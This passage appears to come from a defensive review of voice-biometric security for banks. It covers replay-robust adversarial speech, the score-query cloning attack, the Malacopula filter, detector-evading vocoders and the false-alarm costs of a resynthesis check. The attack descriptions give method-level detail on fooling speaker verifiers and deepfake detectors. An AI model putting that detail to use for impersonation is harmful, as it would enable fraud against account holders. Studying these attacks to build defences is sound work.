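Some verifiers accept only live sound, so the attacker has to play the adversarial sample aloud. *AS2T* (2022), which develops an attack on speaker recognition, describes how loudspeakers and microphones then amplify some frequencies and weaken others. Background noise also covers part of the perturbation, and room echoes add further distortion.

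Wang and colleagues measured how well attacks survive replay. They played adversarial speech through three loudspeakers, costing about $50 to $300, and recorded it on three phones 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio. To make the attacks more robust, they trained a network on pairs of clean and replayed recordings to simulate the loudspeaker and microphone. The attack starts from a simulated replay of the impostor's speech and follows the verifier's gradient. It runs the result through the simulator again after each step and stops only when the verifier accepts the simulated replay. This raised the success rate after real replay by 17.8 percentage points on average, and at least 33.5% of attempts succeeded. A noisy room would probably lower that figure.

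Most of this collection was replayed audio, which may also help explain why the vocoder check did poorly on it. A perturbation that still works after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone doesn't depend on fine detail, so it may well survive a vocoder too, leaving the two scores close. The pooled results can't confirm this explanation.

Adversarial speech generated with a vocoder can also survive replay, at least in speech recognition. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played 100 such utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on smartphones. The recogniser got 78.23% of the words wrong, compared with 7.45% for clean speech replayed the same way. The paper calls this an initial validation, as the test used one indoor setting, a fixed volume and a phone facing the loudspeaker.

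### Other languages and deployed systems

The score-gap experiments have mostly used English speech, so they say little about how the check treats callers who speak other languages.

Verification scores depend on language. In a side experiment in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier trained only on Chinese speech on the English recordings of VoxCeleb1. Its EER was 7.73%, and at a stricter threshold meant to keep false acceptances rare, it rejected 60.26% of the true speakers. They did not measure the score gap after resynthesis, which could be small even in a language where the verifier is inaccurate. Still, the result is a reason to measure the gap separately for each language a bank serves.

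Their paper also shows that a threshold set on one dataset can produce more false alarms on another. They used a deepfake detector, a classifier that tries to tell synthetic speech from real speech, and took the threshold at which it had an EER of 2.85% on a standard benchmark. At that threshold, it flagged 8.05% of genuine VoxCeleb1 recordings as synthetic, nearly three times the benchmark rate. A score-gap threshold is a different quantity, but the operator also sets it on one dataset and applies it to another.

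Evidence from commercial systems is thin, partly because researchers can't get access to them. Hwang and colleagues report that by early 2025 Microsoft's Azure and Amazon had restricted academic testing of their speaker verification services. The researchers then asked two smaller vendors, Picovoice and Phonexia, but did not get approval from either. None of the studies discussed so far reports a result from a deployed score-gap check.

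### Why cloned speech is a different threat

The score-gap check detects perturbations, which cloned speech (synthetic speech that imitates the victim's voice) need not contain. Under the definitions used in these experiments, cloned speech counts as genuine, so accepting it is not counted as a detector error.

Synthetic speech may also be the easiest kind of audio to get past the check. Many speech generators end with a neural vocoder, and Wu and colleagues point out that vocoders were better known as tools for attacking verifiers than for defending them. A second vocoder should be able to closely reproduce audio that came from the first. A cloned voice might score 0.70 and its resynthesized copy 0.69. That small gap would show that the score is stable under resynthesis, but not whether a person spoke.

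Hwang and colleagues combine cloning with a search guided by the verifier's scores. Their attacker has no recording of the victim but can submit audio and see its score. The attacker also has their own speaker model, $F$, and a speech generator, $G$, that turns an embedding $e$ into a voice. The researchers made $G$ by fine-tuning YourTTS, a public text-to-speech model, so that $F(G(e))$ is close to $e$.

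The fastest version of the attack needs 50 queries. The attacker picks 50 ordinary recordings $o_1, \dots, o_{50}$ whose embeddings point in nearly perpendicular directions, submits each one and notes the score $s_i$. Speaker models tend to agree about which voices are similar, so each score is roughly the cosine between $F(o_i)$ and the victim's unknown embedding $e$:

$$s_i \approx F(o_i) \cdot e, \qquad \hat{e} = A^{+} s, \qquad \hat{x} = G\left(\hat{e} / \lVert \hat{e} \rVert\right)$$

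The rows of the matrix $A$ are the 50 embeddings, and its pseudo-inverse $A^{+}$ gives the shortest vector that best fits the scores. This estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.31 to the true embedding. Even so, the generated speech passed five verifiers 62.23% to 91.65% of the time at their EER thresholds, and 17.03% to 59.83% of the time at stricter ones. A slower version searches the generator's inputs step by step. It succeeded against every target tested, averaging about 800 queries at the stricter thresholds, compared with 13,600 for a search over the waveform.

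Hwang and colleagues did not test the attack against a resynthesis check, but there is some reason to think the gap would be small. The 50 probes are ordinary speech, so the check would flag few of them. The final audio also fools verifiers that the generator was never fitted to, which suggests that it resembles the victim's voice in ways a vocoder would preserve. Withholding scores looks like the more direct defence against this attack.

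Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, start from speech that is already synthetic and pass it through a learned filter:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x^{k} * (w \odot c_k)$$

The filter has at most five branches, each with 257 or 1,025 learned coefficients. Branch $k$ raises every amplitude value to the power $k$ and convolves the result with its coefficients $c_k$, which the window $w$ tapers at the ends. The filter then adds up the branches and rescales the sum. The higher powers create new frequencies. Training adjusts the coefficients until the filtered clone's embedding is close to the victim's. The same filter works on speech of any length, so an attacker could run it during a call.

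Todisco and colleagues trained the filters on one verifier, selected the best with a second and tested on a third. The filtered clones fooled all three more often than the unfiltered ones. Filtering also made the speech noticeably worse, and typical ratings on an automatic quality scale fell from between 3 and 4 to between 1 and 2. AASIST, a widely used deepfake detector, detected the filtered clones more easily for nearly all of the 13 synthesis methods. They limit that finding to controlled conditions, since the filter's effect could be mistaken for channel noise on a noisy line.

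They did not try a resynthesis check either, and its outcome is hard to predict. The mel-spectrogram records how a filter reshapes the spectrum, so the filter's effect could carry over into the copy. But the distorted audio is unlike anything in a vocoder's training data, and a poor copy could produce a large gap.

### Can both checks share a pipeline?

A bank worried about voice clones as well as adversarial perturbations would want a deepfake detector alongside the score-gap check. Both can use the incoming recording, but the detector should not use the resynthesised copy, because a detector trained to recognise codecs or vocoders will tend to find their traces in any audio that has been through one.

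In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) passed real and fake speech through seven neural codecs, including the Descript codec and SpeechTokenizer, and ran seven deepfake detectors on the results. The equal error rate (EER) of one large detector, XLS-R-2B, rose from 1.01% on the original audio in the FoR dataset to 29.22% after the Descript codec and 54.94% after SpeechTokenizer, which is worse than guessing. XLS-R-2B had been trained with codec-processed real speech labelled as fake. AASIST had no such training, and its EER on another dataset rose only from 0.83% to 1.62% after the Descript codec, though it did badly on FoR even without compression.

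These numbers fit the paper's explanation that detectors mistake compressed real speech for fakes, but they don't quite prove it, because an EER doesn't show which kind of error increased.

Running the detector on the original recording avoids the problem the bank itself creates, but it doesn't help with callers whose phone or app already uses a neural codec. Abdullah and colleagues propose training a detector on pairs of original and compressed recordings so that it learns to ignore the codec. Their detector's average EER on compressed speech was 12.77%, against 28.67% for the seven existing detectors. The fairer comparison is with their own model trained without the pairs, which averaged about 24%. Nearly all of that improvement came from FoR, where the EER fell from 41.93% to 9.82%. The EER hardly changed on compressed recordings collected from the internet, and it rose from 8.28% to 18.04%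 on the uncompressed versions.

Deepfake detectors also face adaptive attackers. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vocoder to make one detector classify its output as real. That detector's EER rose from 5.8% to 39.05%. The EER of AASIST, which they had not used in the fine-tuning, rose from 0.85% to 21.09%. The detectors were trained on fakes from only the original vocoder, so some of the increase might occur with any change to the vocoder. The altered vocoder runs as fast as the original. Nobody has reported how a score-gap check performs on its speech.

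### A thousand false alarms for nine attacks

Suppose a bank receives one million genuine attempts and ten adversarial ones. It runs the vocoder check at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the 88.6% detection rate that Wu and colleagues measured at a budget of 10. The check flags about 1,000 genuine attempts and about nine attacks. The chance that a flagged attempt is an attack is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.886}{10 \times 0.886 + 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9\%$$

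The next table varies the two rates for the same invented traffic.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88.6% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 88.6% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 88.6% | 100 | 9 | 8% |

Detecting every attack would hardly change the outcome. For half of the flags to be real attacks, the false positive rate would have to be around one in 113,000. No experiment described so far could measure a rate that low, since the usual test set has only 37,720 trials. The mismatch problem also adds false alarms. If the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rises from 0.1% to 1% on a new phone network, there will be 9,000 more of them.

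A thousand false alarms may still be tolerable, because a verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of its users already turns away about 10,000 people per million, so the bank must have some other way to serve them. The deepfake detector would be the larger burden because, at the rate Hwang and colleagues saw on real speech, it would flag about 80,500 genuine attempts.

### Retrying, escalating and running costs

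Fewer than one flag in a hundred comes from an attack, so it makes little sense to reject flagged callers outright. The system can ask them to speak again instead. Honest callers who were flagged once are probably more likely than others to be flagged again, because the same voice, phone and room produce the second recording. If false alarms were pure chance, only about one of the 1,000 honest callers already flagged would be flagged again, but if 30% of them had a large gap again, 300 would be.

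A second attempt also helps the attacker. A single adversarial sample has an 11.4% chance of passing the check, and the chance that at least one of two independent samples passes is 21.5%. An attacker who sees which samples trigger a retry also learns something about the threshold. Asking for a new, random phrase makes a prepared recording useless, though the fast latent attack by Bhattacharya and colleagues might be quick enough for a live call.

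It seems better to escalate a flagged call than to reject it. The caller then enters a passcode or talks to an employee, so honest people are delayed a few minutes rather than locked out of their accounts. At 1,000 false alarms per million attempts and five minutes each, this would take about 83 hours of staff time.

With a fast vocoder, the check needs only modest computing time. Parallel WaveGAN ran 28 times faster than real time on its designers' hardware. At that speed it would need about 50 hours to resynthesize a million five-second recordings, and the verifier would also have to score each recording a second time. Wu and colleagues give no running time for the complete check. The bank could reduce this work by checking only recordings that the verifier is about to accept, because a rejected impostor gains nothing.

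Other designs, such as the six-way ensemble, need more computation. *MDD* calls its method lightweight, but the method needs a transcript of every recording, and its diffusion model uses a schedule of 1,000 steps. The paper reports no timings, but if the model runs every step for each caller, it makes 1,000 passes through a network before the vocoder starts.
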